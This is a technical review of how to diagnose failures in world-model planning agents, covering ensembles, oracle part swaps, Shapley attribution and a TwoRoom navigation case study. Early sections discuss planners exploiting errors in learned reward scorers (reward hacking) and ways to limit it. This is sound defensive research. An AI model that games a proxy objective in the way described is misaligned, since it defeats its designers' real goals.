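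The judge had to be independent of the scorer, because a judge who shares the scorer's mistakes confirms them. When the person who had labelled the scorer's training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other author ranked them, the planner hardly searched and the drawer opened every time.

### Ensembles, pessimism and staying near the data

An ensemble is a set of trained scorers whose disagreement is treated as a sign of error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this for language models. A pessimistic planner penalises plans on which the scorers disagree. In Bakshi and Bose's tests, subtracting one standard deviation from the average of five scorers raised the return on the drawer task from 504 to 801. On plate-slide, the return was 406, compared with 436 for a single scorer. With human labels, the drawer still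 opened in only 1 of 10 runs.

Scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes, so their disagreement underestimated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Lu and colleagues tested a consensus of checkpoints, which has the same limitation. They note that using several models multiplies the compute needed for inference and cannot correct an error in the objective.

Pessimism can also penalise uncertainty that has no bearing on the choice. An error that raises every candidate's cost equally does not change which one is chosen, but a penalty on absolute uncertainty still discourages the agent from entering regions where such errors occur. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead penalises uncertainty about the difference between the chosen policy and plausible alternatives.

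Another safeguard keeps the agent close to a reference policy whose behaviour the data cover. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that penalising differences between the states and actions the agent visits and those the reference policy visits can guarantee an improvement in true reward, provided the proxy and true reward have a known correlation $r$ under the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This factor is 0.44 for $r = 0.9$ and 0.87 for $r = 0.5$, so a less correlated proxy requires a stronger penalty, which keeps the agent closer to the reference policy.

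A penalty may prevent the agent from ever finding a good plan unlike anything in the data. It may also only stop the optimisation early. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning tests, a KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) instead combines model error with distance from the data in a certificate. A world model passes if no fixed action appears to beat the planner by more than a set tolerance.

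In Bakshi and Bose's tests, labelling trajectories produced by the planner helped most. They used half of their 500 drawer labels on trajectories from a planner that used the first 250. Hard search then reached 834 instead of 504. With the pessimistic ensemble it reached 975, about the same as with 2,000 labels from the original data. Collecting labels this way requires running the planner while its score is still unreliable, which may be unsafe on a real robot. The new labels also become training data, so the retrained scorer needs another pressure test on tasks it has not seen.

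## Replacing one part with a perfect one, and sharing blame among parts

If the predictor is causing an agent's failures, the agent should succeed more often with an error-free predictor. In perfect-part replacement, the tester checks this by swapping one learned part for an error-free version, leaving the rest alone and running the agent again. Papers usually call this an oracle test.

Records of the agent's own behaviour cannot replace the experiment, however many episodes they cover. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves this with a small example. An agent chooses among three actions, and success is worth 1. Its model predicts that all three will fail. Its planner considers only the first two and breaks ties by choosing the first, so the agent always takes the first action, which does fail. The second action would succeed with probability $1-\lambda$, and the third would always succeed.

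With a correct model, the planner would take the second action and earn $1-\lambda$ on average. The model therefore causes $1-\lambda$ of the loss, and the planner's failure to consider the third action causes the remaining $\lambda$. But the agent never tries the second action, so its records look the same for every value of $\lambda$. The model also looks perfect in these records, because its prediction for the only action taken is correct.

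### What else each swap changes

A swap rarely changes only the intended part.

| Part | Error-free version | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | The simulator runs each candidate, and the encoder turns the final image into a latent | The rollout no longer depends on the current latent |
| Representation | The simulator's true state | The predictor needs retraining, and the metric has new units |
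| Metric | True distance to the goal along the route | The search may become easier |
| Planner | Exhaustive search, or a known solution added to the candidates | Exhaustive search also finds the most overrated plans, and a known solution adds outside information |

The predictor is the easiest part to replace. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) copies the state of the running episode into a second simulator, executes each candidate there and encodes the last image. On Cube, copying the physics data is enough. On PushT, setting the positions does not restore the internal state of the physics solver, so the second simulator replays every action from the start of the episode. It runs each candidate to its end, even if the candidate passes through the goal midway, because the learned predictor does the same and stopping at the goal would have changed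 the metric as well as the predictor.

This swap can hide a fault in the representation. The simulator's state includes the velocity of every object, while a latent of a single image usually does not, so a rise in success may come from the velocity and not from better prediction. In *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026), where a robot handles moving objects, replacing only the estimated velocity with the true one raised success from 83.3 to 92.3 percent over 300 scenes. Replacing the synthesised images as well raised it to 94.0 percent. The paper reports no test that replaced the images alone, so their separate effect is unknown.

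A learned metric can cause the opposite problem, making a perfect predictor look harmful. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* found that a learned cost has to be trained on predicted latents, because the planner scores those. Such a cost may do worse on the latents of real images, which a perfect predictor would produce.

The representation can't be cleanly replaced on its own, because the predictor and the metric both work on latents. A tester can compare two agents that both use the simulator as the predictor, one scoring outcomes by latent distance and the other by distance between true states. The difference in their performance measures the combined effect of the representation and the metric, and a probe can help separate the two. The exact-dynamics test by Alrasheed and colleagues removed the encoder, the predictor and the latent metric at once. It could show that true distance was a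 poor guide to far targets, but not how much each removed part had contributed.

Replacing only the metric is difficult because a predicted latent has no physical position. The tester has to either decode a position with a probe, which adds the probe's errors, or take it from the simulator, which also replaces the predictor. A distance measured along the route also removes local minima, so a gain may partly reflect an easier search.

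Exhaustive search is possible only for small problems. Allowing three values for each of the 50 numbers in a PushT plan gives about $7 \times 10^{23}$ plans. A perfect planner can also lower the success rate, because the plan with the best predicted score may not succeed. In machine translation, for example, exact search often returned an empty sentence. Adding a known solution to the candidates avoids exhaustive search, but shows only whether that solution would get the best score.

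### True dynamics on TwoRoom and Cube

In *IMWM*, Gao and colleagues replaced LeWorldModel's predictor with the simulator, which computed the outcome of each candidate. They kept the encoder, metric, CEM budget and replanning schedule the same. Success on Cube rose from 66.2 to 76.8 percent, while success on TwoRoom went from 87.7 to 85.5 percent, with each rate measured over 600 episodes.

Treating the episodes as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 16 points for the gain on Cube and -6 to +2 points for the change on TwoRoom. The intervals should probably be wider, because half of the runs reuse data seeds with a new planner seed. Prediction errors therefore caused some failures on Cube, but the small drop on TwoRoom is not evidence that using the true dynamics hurt performance.

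The agent with true dynamics still failed 139 Cube episodes and 87 TwoRoom episodes. In 127 of the Cube failures and 86 of the TwoRoom failures, none of the logged candidate populations contained a plan that reached the goal. When a population did contain such plans, the metric ranked one of them first at least 95.6 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues conclude that the search was at fault. They limit the claim to these two tasks with the original cost and budget, and leave out PushT because of a problem with its simulated physics.

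The metric may still have contributed, because CEM uses it to decide where to sample next. When a logged population contained any goal-reaching plans, they made up about 93 to 95 percent of it. Populations that uniform usually come from late in a search, so earlier rounds may have contained good plans that the metric ranked too low to keep. The known-solution test would not detect this, because with true dynamics a plan that ends exactly at the goal has a cost of zero, and no candidate can have a lower cost. The test would therefore count every failure on a goal within the planning horizon as a search failure, even if the metric had steered the search into a wall.

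Gao and colleagues tried two repairs, both of which keep the learned predictor. One starts the search from a retrieved demonstration. The other adds a score, learned from demonstrations, for how well an action sequence suits the start and goal. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | TwoRoom | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.7 | 66.2 |
| True dynamics | 85.5 | 76.8 |
| Search starts from a demonstration | 98.2 | 88.3 |
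| Learned score added to the metric | 98.8 | 76.8 |
| Both repairs | 99.2 | 94.7 |

On Cube, changing where the search starts helped most, which supports the search diagnosis. On TwoRoom, changing the metric worked just as well as changing the start. The learned score has ten times the weight of the latent distance on that task, so it almost replaces the original metric. Vesessook and Yang also repaired a TwoRoom agent by measuring the distance at a different step. The absence of good candidates on TwoRoom therefore does not rule out a faulty metric.

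### The gap between true and learned dynamics

*Counterfactual Planning Gap* turns the predictor swap into a single number. If the planner succeeds in $s_o$ of $n_o$ episodes with true dynamics and in $s_\ell$ of $n_\ell$ with learned dynamics, the gap is

$$\mathrm{CPG} = \frac{s_o}{n_o} - \frac{s_\ell}{n_\ell}$$

With the extra success and failure in each group, a group's adjusted rate is $\tilde p = (s+1)/(n+2)$ and the variance of that rate is $v = \tilde p(1-\tilde p)/(n+2)$. The 95 percent interval is then

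$$(\tilde p_o - \tilde p_\ell) \pm 1.96\sqrt{v_o + v_\ell}$$

On the pendulum task, CEM succeeded in 132 of 150 episodes with true dynamics and in none with learned dynamics, a gap of 88 percentage points (interval 81 to 92).

The paper attributes the gap to the model, since only the dynamics change. But its results depend heavily on the planner. Each row of the table compares random sampling with CEM on one task, and both planners use the same learned dynamics from TD-MPC2, a published model-based agent. In the Cartpole task, a moving cart has to swing a pole upright.

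| Task and planner | Episodes per group | True dynamics | Learned dynamics | Gap and interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, random sampling | 10 | 30% | 0% | 30 (-6 to 56) |
| Pendulum, CEM | 150 | 88% | 0% | 88 (81 to 92) |
| Cartpole, random sampling | 30 | 90% | 50% | 40 (17 to 58) |
| Cartpole, CEM | 30 | 50% | 53% | -3 (-28 to 21) |

On Cartpole, the gap disappears with CEM because CEM does much worse than random sampling with the true dynamics. Someone who tested only CEM might conclude that the learned model was as good as the simulator. A small gap is informative only if the planner does well with the true dynamics.

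The paper also uses the intervals to identify the bottleneck. By its rules, the bottleneck is the model if the interval lies above zero, and the planner if the interval includes zero and both success rates are within 5 points of zero. A bad metric would also produce the second result, because both agents use the same score.

### When perfect dynamics make an agent fail

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that some agents performed much worse with a perfect model. These agents use a fixed set of recordings to train a dynamics model, then train a policy on imagined rollouts of a few steps, each starting from a recorded state. To protect the policy from model errors, most such methods subtract a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, all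 these methods failed on most of the environments tested.

The swap also removed the penalty, because a perfect model has no uncertainty. Without it, the methods all reduce to the same procedure, which has a fault of its own. The procedure learns a value $Q(s,a)$, the reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $\pi$ the policy and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If every rollout stops after $k$ steps, some states can be reached at step $k$ but never earlier. Sims and colleagues call them edge-of-reach states. They appear in the updates only as $s'$, so their values influence other values but no update ever corrects them.

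Suppose no state has a true value above 100, but the network gives an edge-of-reach state a value of 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no reward on the way, the state before it gets 990 and the one before that about 980. The policy learns to head for the overrated state, and more rollouts do not correct the error because none continues from that state.

Sims and colleagues checked whether exploitation of model errors could explain the inflated values instead. That explanation would have required imagined rewards of about $10^8$, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. In a simple environment, correcting only the values of the edge-of-reach states solved the problem.

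They conclude that the uncertainty penalties, which were designed to correct for model errors, had worked mainly by limiting this problem. Their method, Reach-Aware Value Learning, replaces the penalty on the dynamics with pessimistic value estimates. It did well on the standard benchmark and kept working with the true dynamics. A planner that only measures the distance to a goal latent avoids this problem because it has no learned values to inflate.

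Sims and colleagues also tested partial swaps, mixing the next states and rewards of the learned and true models in different proportions. No real predictor will be perfect, so an engineer can use such a test to see whether a modest improvement would help.

### Replacing perfect parts with learned ones

A tester can also start with perfect parts and replace them with learned ones. A student project from a Stanford reinforcement-learning course (2026) did this for a simulated arm that must put a cube into a tight hole. A trained policy proposes the next 16 movements and an image of the expected result. CEM then adjusts the movements so that their predicted outcome matches the image. The project took the starting plan and target image either from a scripted expert or from the policy, and ran 50 episodes in each condition.

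| Dynamics | Starting plan | Target image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | Policy | None | 34% |
| Simulator | Expert | Expert | 86% |
| Simulator | Expert | Policy | 76% |
| Simulator | Policy | Expert | 58% |
| Simulator | Policy | Policy | 56% |
| Learned | Policy | Policy | 32% |
| Learned, with extra data | Policy | Policy | 48% |

The starting plan made the largest difference. With the policy's own plan and target, even the true dynamics reached only 56 percent, so the learned model should be compared with that figure. The first learned model did no better than no planning. It predicted that failed grasps would succeed, and in 56 percent of episodes the arm never lifted the cube. Adding recordings of the policy's own attempts to the training data reduced that share to 34 percent.

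With 50 episodes per condition, only the larger differences are clear. The improvement from 34 to 48 percent is seven episodes, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about -5 to +33 points, treating the two groups as independent. The student also chose CEM's settings using the simulator, which may favour the rows with true dynamics.

Switching from the expert's target image to the policy's lowered performance by 10 points when the starting plan came from the expert, but by only 2 when it came from the policy. The harm from a bad target therefore seems to depend on the starting plan, although the 8-point difference amounts to only four episodes.

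### Two faults that hide each other

The dependence between parts can be much stronger, as in this invented example.

| | Learned planner | Perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor | 20% | 21% |
| Perfect predictor | 22% | 80% |

"Learned planner" here means the agent's usual search. The predictor and the search are both bad, but replacing either one alone gains almost nothing, so a tester who tried the swaps separately might conclude that both work. The agent needs a search that proposes a good plan and predictions that rank that plan highly, so fixing only one of them helps little.

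*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), which tests a modular investment agent, identifies a part as a bottleneck if replacing it with a perfect one improves the agent's performance. If performance doesn't improve, the paper treats the result as unresolved, because a later part may not be using the improved output.

Shapley values are a common way to divide the total gain. Each part receives its average gain over all the orders in which the parts could be replaced. With two parts there are two orders:

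$$\phi_{\text{predictor}} = \tfrac12\big[(22-20) + (80-21)\big] = 30.5$$

$$\phi_{\text{planner}} = \tfrac12\big[(21-20) + (80-22)\big] = 29.5$$

The shares add up to the full gain of 60 points, but an engineer cannot use them to predict the gain from a single repair. Suppose another agent succeeds in 20 percent of episodes originally, 50.5 percent with a perfect predictor, 49.5 percent with a perfect planner and 80 percent with both. Its shares are also 30.5 and 29.5, but repairing its predictor alone gains 30.5 points, compared with 2 points in the first agent.

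The two agents differ in their interaction, which is the joint gain minus the two single gains. It is $60 - 2 - 1 = 57$ points for the first agent and 0 for the second. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* reports the interaction as a share of the joint gain, which is 95 percent for the first agent. Reports that give Shapley shares should also include the full table.

Repairs can also overlap. In Gao and colleagues' TwoRoom results, starting from a demonstration gained 10.5 points, adding the learned score gained 11.1, and doing both gained 11.5, an interaction of about -10 points. Either change alone gets nearly all of the gain, but an engineer who saw only the Shapley shares, 5.45 and 6.05, might think both were needed.

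The full table doubles in size with each added part. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) needs all eight combinations of modelled and actual values for three component models. These take only a second or two to compute because the outputs that are slow to compute already exist. An agent, however, has to run new episodes for each combination. Four parts have 16 combinations, which require 2,400 episodes at 150 each. Some of the combinations are also impossible to build.

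A part's share of the blame also depends on what replaces it. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared three ways of assigning blame in teams of language-model agents, by removing an agent, replacing its model or improving its prompt. The three methods identified different agents, and the most critical agents were not always those with the most room for improvement. Shapley shares also don't account for the effort needed to improve each part. In a robot, a perfect predictor might add 30 points, but getting close to one might take a year, while a wider search might add 10 points in an afternoon.

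### Errors that cancel

Replacing one part with a perfect one can also lower success when two parts have errors that cancel. Suppose a dot has to move 10 units, give or take 1. The predictor underestimates movement, so a plan it expects to cover 10 units really covers 12. The planner executes an average of its best candidates, which shortens the movement by a sixth. The dot moves $12 \times 5/6 = 10$ units and succeeds. With a perfect predictor, the plan would really cover 10 units, and averaging would shorten the movement to about 8.3, so the dot would fail.

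With perfect dynamics, the planner finds candidates that actually cover 10 units, but averaging shortens them to 8.3. With the learned predictor and a planner that does not shorten the plan, the dot moves 12 units. Either swap alone turns a success into a failure, while replacing both parts keeps the success. If the tester judged each part by its swap alone, the two faulty parts would look better than their perfect versions.

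Errors that cancel each other can also hide the time steps responsible for a failure. Li and colleagues' method for finding harmful predictions, which also uses Shapley values, assumes that harmful steps push the return in the same direction. If one error in a stretch of steps raises the return and another lowers it, the search could discard that stretch as harmless. In their tests, learned models' errors mostly pushed the return in one direction. For example, DIAMOND's predicted Pong return was too high by an average of 0.6 points after 100 steps and 23.9 after 2,000.

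### Error analysis by parts

Ng describes a simpler method that assigns each failure to one part. His example is a detector that finds a cat in a photograph and crops the image, followed by a classifier that decides whether the cat is Siamese. When the system makes a mistake, the tester draws the correct box by hand and runs the classifier again. The tester blames the detector if the answer is now right and the classifier if it is still wrong. In a longer chain, the tester corrects one output after another until the final answer is right. If 90 of 100 mistakes come from the detector, it deserves more attention, and the tester has 90 examples to study.

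Ng requires an order in which each part depends only on earlier ones, and warns that switching the order of two parts may change the results slightly. When the parts interact strongly, the change can be very large. In 100 episodes of the invented agent whose success rises from 20 to 80 percent, correcting the predictor first repairs 2 of the 80 failures, so the planner gets the blame for the other 78. Correcting the planner first repairs 1, so the predictor gets the blame for 79. These counts assume that no correction breaks an episode that already worked.

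The order is also unclear in an agent that searches, because the planner proposes candidates, the predictor and metric score them, and the planner uses those scores to choose the next candidates. The method works better for a single decision with a fixed set of candidates, where the tester can correct the predicted outcomes first and the metric second.

Twenty of the 100 episodes fail even with both parts perfect, and Ng's procedure would still assign them to the last part. Ng treats a similar case separately, blaming the design when every part of a self-driving system does as well as a person given the same input but the whole system drives worse than a person. For example, the path planner may need lane markings that no earlier part supplies. In a model-based agent, the design might lack velocity or a longer planning horizon.

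### Simulated repairs in an image captioner

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used people to simulate repairs to a system that writes captions for photographs. In this system, a detector lists words to describe the photograph, a language model writes up to 500 captions from the list, and a reranker picks one. Paid workers corrected the output of one part, the rest of the system ran on the corrected output, and other workers judged the final caption. The table covers 1,000 images.

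| Corrected part | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the designers had expected to matter most. The three single gains add up to 27.5 points and the joint gain is 29.1, so testing each part alone would have given a fairly good estimate of the total here.

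Some individual repairs made captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers removed the incorrect word "computer" from the detector's list. The new caption was worse because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear with glasses and described a person instead. Correcting only the detector's words for activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, from 57.8 to 57.1 percent. Nushi and colleagues concluded that a better detector would also need a better language model.

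For 19.2 percent of images, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten they saw, so reranking those ten could not have helped. A planner has the same limit when none of its candidate plans would succeed.

The full set of corrections cost $1,850, which is cheap compared with building three better parts. But the method requires outputs that people can read and correct. Nobody can correct a vector of 192 numbers by hand, so testing a model-based agent this way requires a simulator to supply the corrected latents. The workers' corrections also had to resemble improvements that engineers could make. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the corrections to estimate the effect of an imperfect repair.

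### Confirming the diagnosis with a repair

Replacing a part with a perfect one can show which part is failing without showing why. In *Modeling What Changes* (2026), a robot must push one of three objects to a goal. The planner solved every episode with a perfect model and none with either of two learned models, while random actions solved 15 percent. The predictor was clearly the failing part. The paper traced the problem to states that the planner visited but the training data lacked, then changed one model's inputs and retrained both on more varied data.

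One of the retrained models still solved nothing. The other halved the final distance to the goal and succeeded in 23 percent of episodes, which was not significantly better than the random agent's 15 percent. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 380 episodes per agent. Swapping in a perfect predictor had confirmed that the predictor was the problem, but the retraining results did not establish that the paper had found the main cause of the predictor's failure.

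The pendulum experiment in *Counterfactual Planning Gap* shows that a repair can improve the measure it targets without helping the agent. Increasing a small network's training data from 200 to 20,000 random transitions cut its validation error from 0.0651 to 0.0004, but the agent failed all 450 test episodes across the three training sizes. None of 2,000 states sampled from random movements was close to upright, while the planner with true dynamics spent about a fifth of its time there, so more random data could not supply the missing states. The paper recommends collecting data near the upright position, and that repair would need its own test.

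A diagnosis is confirmed only when the repair improves results on new episodes. Rerunning the old failures is not enough, because some of them were bad luck. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance of solving any episode, and it fails 20 out of 100. If those 20 were rerun with new random seeds and no repair, the agent would solve about 16 of them. The original and repaired agents should therefore run on the same new episodes with equal budgets, and the comparison has to include episodes that the original agent solves, since the repair can cause failures there.

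## A complete diagnosis worked through: long-distance navigation in two rooms

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh applied most of these tests to a single agent, which used a LeWorldModel that Singh had trained on TwoRoom. Each start and goal came from the same recording. The agent reached 47 of 50 goals (94 percent) when the goal came 25 steps after the start, but only 13 of 50 (26 percent) when it came 100 steps after. The agent planned 25 steps at a time and had 50 steps to reach a near goal or 150 to reach a far one. Singh kept the encoder and predictor frozen throughout and ran every test on a laptop.

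### Checking the test code and the goals

The test code gave exactly the success rates that Singh had published for the same episodes, including 14 percent for the released LeWorldModel weights on the far goals. In earlier checks of the simulator, re-rendering recorded positions gave identical pixels, and replaying 40 recorded actions reproduced the recorded path without error. A fault in the test code is therefore an unlikely cause of the drop. The evaluation is deterministic, so the exact match does not show how much the results would vary with another seed.

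The far goals come from a narrower set of recordings. No recording is longer than 101 frames, so only 6,056 of the 10,000 contain a goal 100 steps after a start. Nearly all of these ran to the limit because the policy collecting the data had not reached its own target. The goals are reachable, since the recorded dot reached them, but part of the drop from 94 to 26 percent could come from these episodes being harder. Singh's later comparisons avoid this problem by testing every metric on the same 50 episodes.

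### Predictions up to 75 steps ahead

The predictor could be at fault if its errors build up over a long rollout. On recorded action sequences, its error relative to the no-movement baseline was 0.066 after 5 steps, 0.090 after 25, 0.152 after 50 and 0.189 after 75. The recordings were too short to test 100 steps, but the planner plans at most 25 steps ahead.

This rules out a breakdown of the predictor on recorded actions. CEM's candidates differ from those because they hold one action for five steps. To imitate this, Singh gave the predictor the average action of each recorded block, and the one-step error ratio was 0.116 instead of 0.068. That is still low, but only a test on the planner's own candidates, or a successful repair that leaves the predictor unchanged, could completely rule out the predictor as the cause of the failure.

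### Latent distance stops growing

Singh next tested the metric without predictions, by encoding images of recorded positions and comparing the latent distances between them with the true distances. The arena is about 192 units across, and an episode succeeds if the agent gets within 16 units of the goal.

| True distance | Average latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 | 0.668 |
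| 20–40 | 18.52 | 0.182 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 | 0.115 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 | 0.104 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 | 0.122 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 | -0.029 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 | falling |
| 150–300 | 19.93 | falling |

The overall correlation was 0.426. Pairs less than 20 units apart have more than three quarters of the highest average latent distance, which leaves little room to distinguish between pairs that are farther apart. The curve is almost flat from about 80 units and falls slightly after 120. The plateau is close to 19.6, the average distance between two unrelated Gaussian latents with 192 coordinates.

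The agent's failures fit this pattern. It reached all the far goals less than 60 units away, 37 percent of those between 60 and 100 units away, and 6 percent of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of its 37 failures, the dot ended farther from the goal than it started.

Individual goals can have larger dips than the average fall of less than 4 percent, which seems too small to explain so many runs in the wrong direction. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* includes maps of the latent cost at 1,882 positions, made with a separately trained LeWorldModel. Some regions far from the goal have a much lower cost than their surroundings. In two failed runs, the dot stopped 83 and 93 pixels from the goal by the shortest route, at positions where the cost was among the lowest 5 percent on the map.

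The metric is therefore unreliable even on real images, so a perfect predictor would not fix it. It is still unclear whether the latents contain the position at all.

### Reading the position from the latents

Singh fitted a linear probe on 350 positions and tested it on 150 others. The probe had an $R^2$ of 0.992 and an average error of 1.72 units, about a tenth of the success tolerance. Distances between decoded positions correlated with true distances at 0.990 and kept rising with them over the whole range.

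This rules out missing position information as the cause of the failure and leaves the metric as the most likely cause. It also agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the position directions contribute less than 1 percent of the squared latent distance.

### Changing only the metric

To confirm the diagnosis, Singh tested two other metrics, keeping the encoder, predictor and CEM settings the same. The first was the distance between decoded positions. The second was a learned time score that, like Li and colleagues' reachability model, predicts the number of steps between two latents and needs no position labels. Its average error on held-out recordings was 12.8 steps.

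| Metric | 25 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 94% | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 92% | 88% |
| Learned time score | 98% | 98% |

On the far goals, replacing latent distance with decoded position solved 31 episodes that had failed and caused no new failures. Replacing it with the time score solved 37 and caused one new failure. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance. On the near goals, the differences were one and two episodes, so neither replacement clearly helped or hurt.

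With a limit of 50 steps instead of 150, the agent still reached 92 percent of the far goals using the time score, compared with 20 percent using latent distance. Extra time therefore does not explain the improvement. The repaired agent typically arrived after 24 to 49 steps. Many goals "100 steps away" were only one or two plans away because the recorded dot had taken an indirect path, so the agent never needed accurate predictions 100 steps ahead.

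### Why a worse estimate of distance can give better plans

The time score had a correlation of 0.82 with straight-line distance, compared with 0.99 for decoded position. But straight-line distance ignores the wall, so Singh compared pairs of positions in the same room with pairs equally far apart on opposite sides of the wall. The middle columns give the predicted number of steps.

| Straight-line distance | Same room | Across the wall | Ratio | Ratio for squared latent distance |
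|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 1.16 | 0.87 |
| 40–60 | 35.1 | 45.2 | 1.29 | 0.95 |
| 60–80 | 45.0 | 56.4 | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| 80–100 | 54.5 | 68.9 | 1.26 | 1.02 |

On average, the time score is 24 percent higher across the wall, while squared latent distance is 4 percent lower. Decoded-position distance is the same by construction.

Suppose one plan leaves the dot behind the wall, 50 units from the goal, and another brings it into the goal's room, 70 units away. Decoded position favours the first plan because it ends closer to the goal. The time score is about 45 steps for both, despite the 20-unit difference in distance. It would favour the second plan if the route in the goal's room were slightly shorter.

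Singh concludes that a planner needs to know how long a goal takes to reach rather than how near it is. The reasoning is sound, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the success rates suggest. The two repairs differ by only 5 episodes out of 50. Even if the time score solved every episode that decoded position solved, plus five more, that difference could be chance. Li and colleagues' results on their 40 tasks also slightly favor the time score.

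The wall also explains little of the rise from 26 to 88 percent, because the ratio changes only from 0.96 to 1.00 when decoded position replaces latent distance. Most of that gain probably comes from a metric that keeps rising with distance.

### A second model reverses the order

Singh repeated the repairs with the released LeWorldModel weights. The model's latent distance flattens in the same way, and its correlation with true distance is 0.388. On the far goals, using decoded position as the metric raised success from 14 to 70 percent, while using the time score raised it to only 34 percent. The difference between the two metrics is too large to be chance, regardless of which episodes succeeded under each.

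Singh traces the reversal to a mismatch in the time score's inputs. The first version of the score was trained on pairs of encoded images, but a planner gives it a predicted latent and an encoded goal. Replacing one encoded latent with a predicted one raised the score's average error from 12.5 to 12.9 steps with Singh's own model, and from 10.4 to 18.0 steps with the released weights, whose one-step prediction error is more than three times as high. A linear probe is likely to lose less accuracy on unfamiliar latents than a nonlinear network.

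Singh then trained the score on predicted latents as well, which cut its error on them to 8.2 steps. The 34 percent comes from this improved version, so the original mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. The improved score has a lower average error than the one that reached 98 percent with Singh's model.

One possible reason is that Singh measured the average error on rollouts of recorded actions, while CEM favors outcomes whose remaining steps are underestimated. Such outcomes may be too rare in those rollouts to affect the average much. A tester could check this by executing CEM's final candidates and comparing the predicted number of steps with the length of the remaining route. A pressure test would also help, because if CEM is exploiting errors in the score, success should fall as the search grows.

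### Better predictions and a worse metric

Singh also compared four models to see whether metric quality explains which of them reach far goals. Singh trained Run 0 and Run 2 before correcting how actions and images enter the network. The rank correlation is between latent distance and true distance.

| Model | One-step prediction error | Rank correlation | Far goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | 0.829 | 0.872 | 80% |
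| Run 0 | – | 0.846 | 66% |
| Corrected model | 0.116 | 0.445 | 26% |
| Released weights | 0.410 | 0.423 | 14% |

Ranking the four models by success gives the same order as ranking them by rank correlation. If the two orderings were unrelated, they would agree by chance about 4 percent of the time. Singh adds that models with less accurate predictions succeed more often, but the table does not fully support this, because the released weights predict less accurately than the corrected model and also reach fewer far goals.

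The clearest comparison is between Run 0 and the corrected model, which differ only in four corrections, according to Singh's reproduction. These change how the data loader groups actions, the width of the network that reads them, and the scaling of actions and images. Together they cut the prediction loss on held-out data by a factor of 36, but success on far goals fell from 66 to 26 percent. Choosing between the two by prediction loss would therefore have meant picking the worse model for far goals. With the time score, the corrected model reached 98 percent, more than any of the four models did with latent distance.

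These comparisons cannot show which setting damaged the metric, because each model comes from a single training run and the four corrections were made at the same time. The later paper lists another possible cause, the number of past frames the predictor receives. It gives this number as one for both early models and three for the other two. But the reproduction lists three frames for Run 0. If that is right, the number of frames does not explain the difference between Run 0 and the corrected model.

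### Running the missing known-solution test

Singh never compared a known solution with CEM's candidates. The recorded solutions take 100 steps, too long for a 25-step plan. The repaired agent's routes are shorter, but they can stop anywhere within 16 units of the goal, where the latent distance may already be large. A scripted route would work better. For an earlier experiment, Singh used a program that steered the dot through the door using true positions, and it reached all 220 goals.

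The test would run as follows on each failed episode.

1. Use the program to write a route that ends exactly on the goal, and replay it to check that it works.
2. Lengthen the planning horizon from 25 to 50 steps, and pad shorter routes with zero movement.
3. Run CEM at this horizon with the original latent distance, and compare the route's predicted cost with that of the cheapest candidate.

The route would probably score better than CEM's plan in many episodes, as Jia and colleagues found on the similar Wall task. Those episodes would be labelled search failures, but the metric could still be partly responsible because it may have steered CEM away from the door.

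To test the metric, the tester should also use it to score only the first 25 steps of the route, since the original planner can look no further in its first decision. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) warns that the necessary first steps of a detour can look worse than useless ones if the planning horizon ends before the benefit of the detour appears. If a candidate that stays behind the wall gets a better score than these 25 steps, the metric is steering the planner away from the start of a working route.

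### Independent tests of the same diagnosis

Singh also did not try a perfect predictor or a larger search with the original metric. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* reports both tests, on new TwoRoom episodes in which the start and goal are always in different rooms. With latent distance as the metric, success fell from 91 percent for goals 25 steps ahead to 27 percent for goals 75 steps ahead. Searching four times as many candidates raised success by at most 3.2 percentage points on the farthest goals of any task.

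The paper's replacement metric links each of 5,000 encoded training images to its nearest neighbours and measures the shortest path along these links. Latent distance is still reliable between nearby images, so a chain of short links can follow the route through the door. At 75 steps, this metric reached 95 percent. Two more training runs of the same model gave 96 and 86 percent, compared with about 32 and 31 percent for latent distance, so the fault does not depend on one training seed. Two links that cut through the wall partly explain the 86 percent result.

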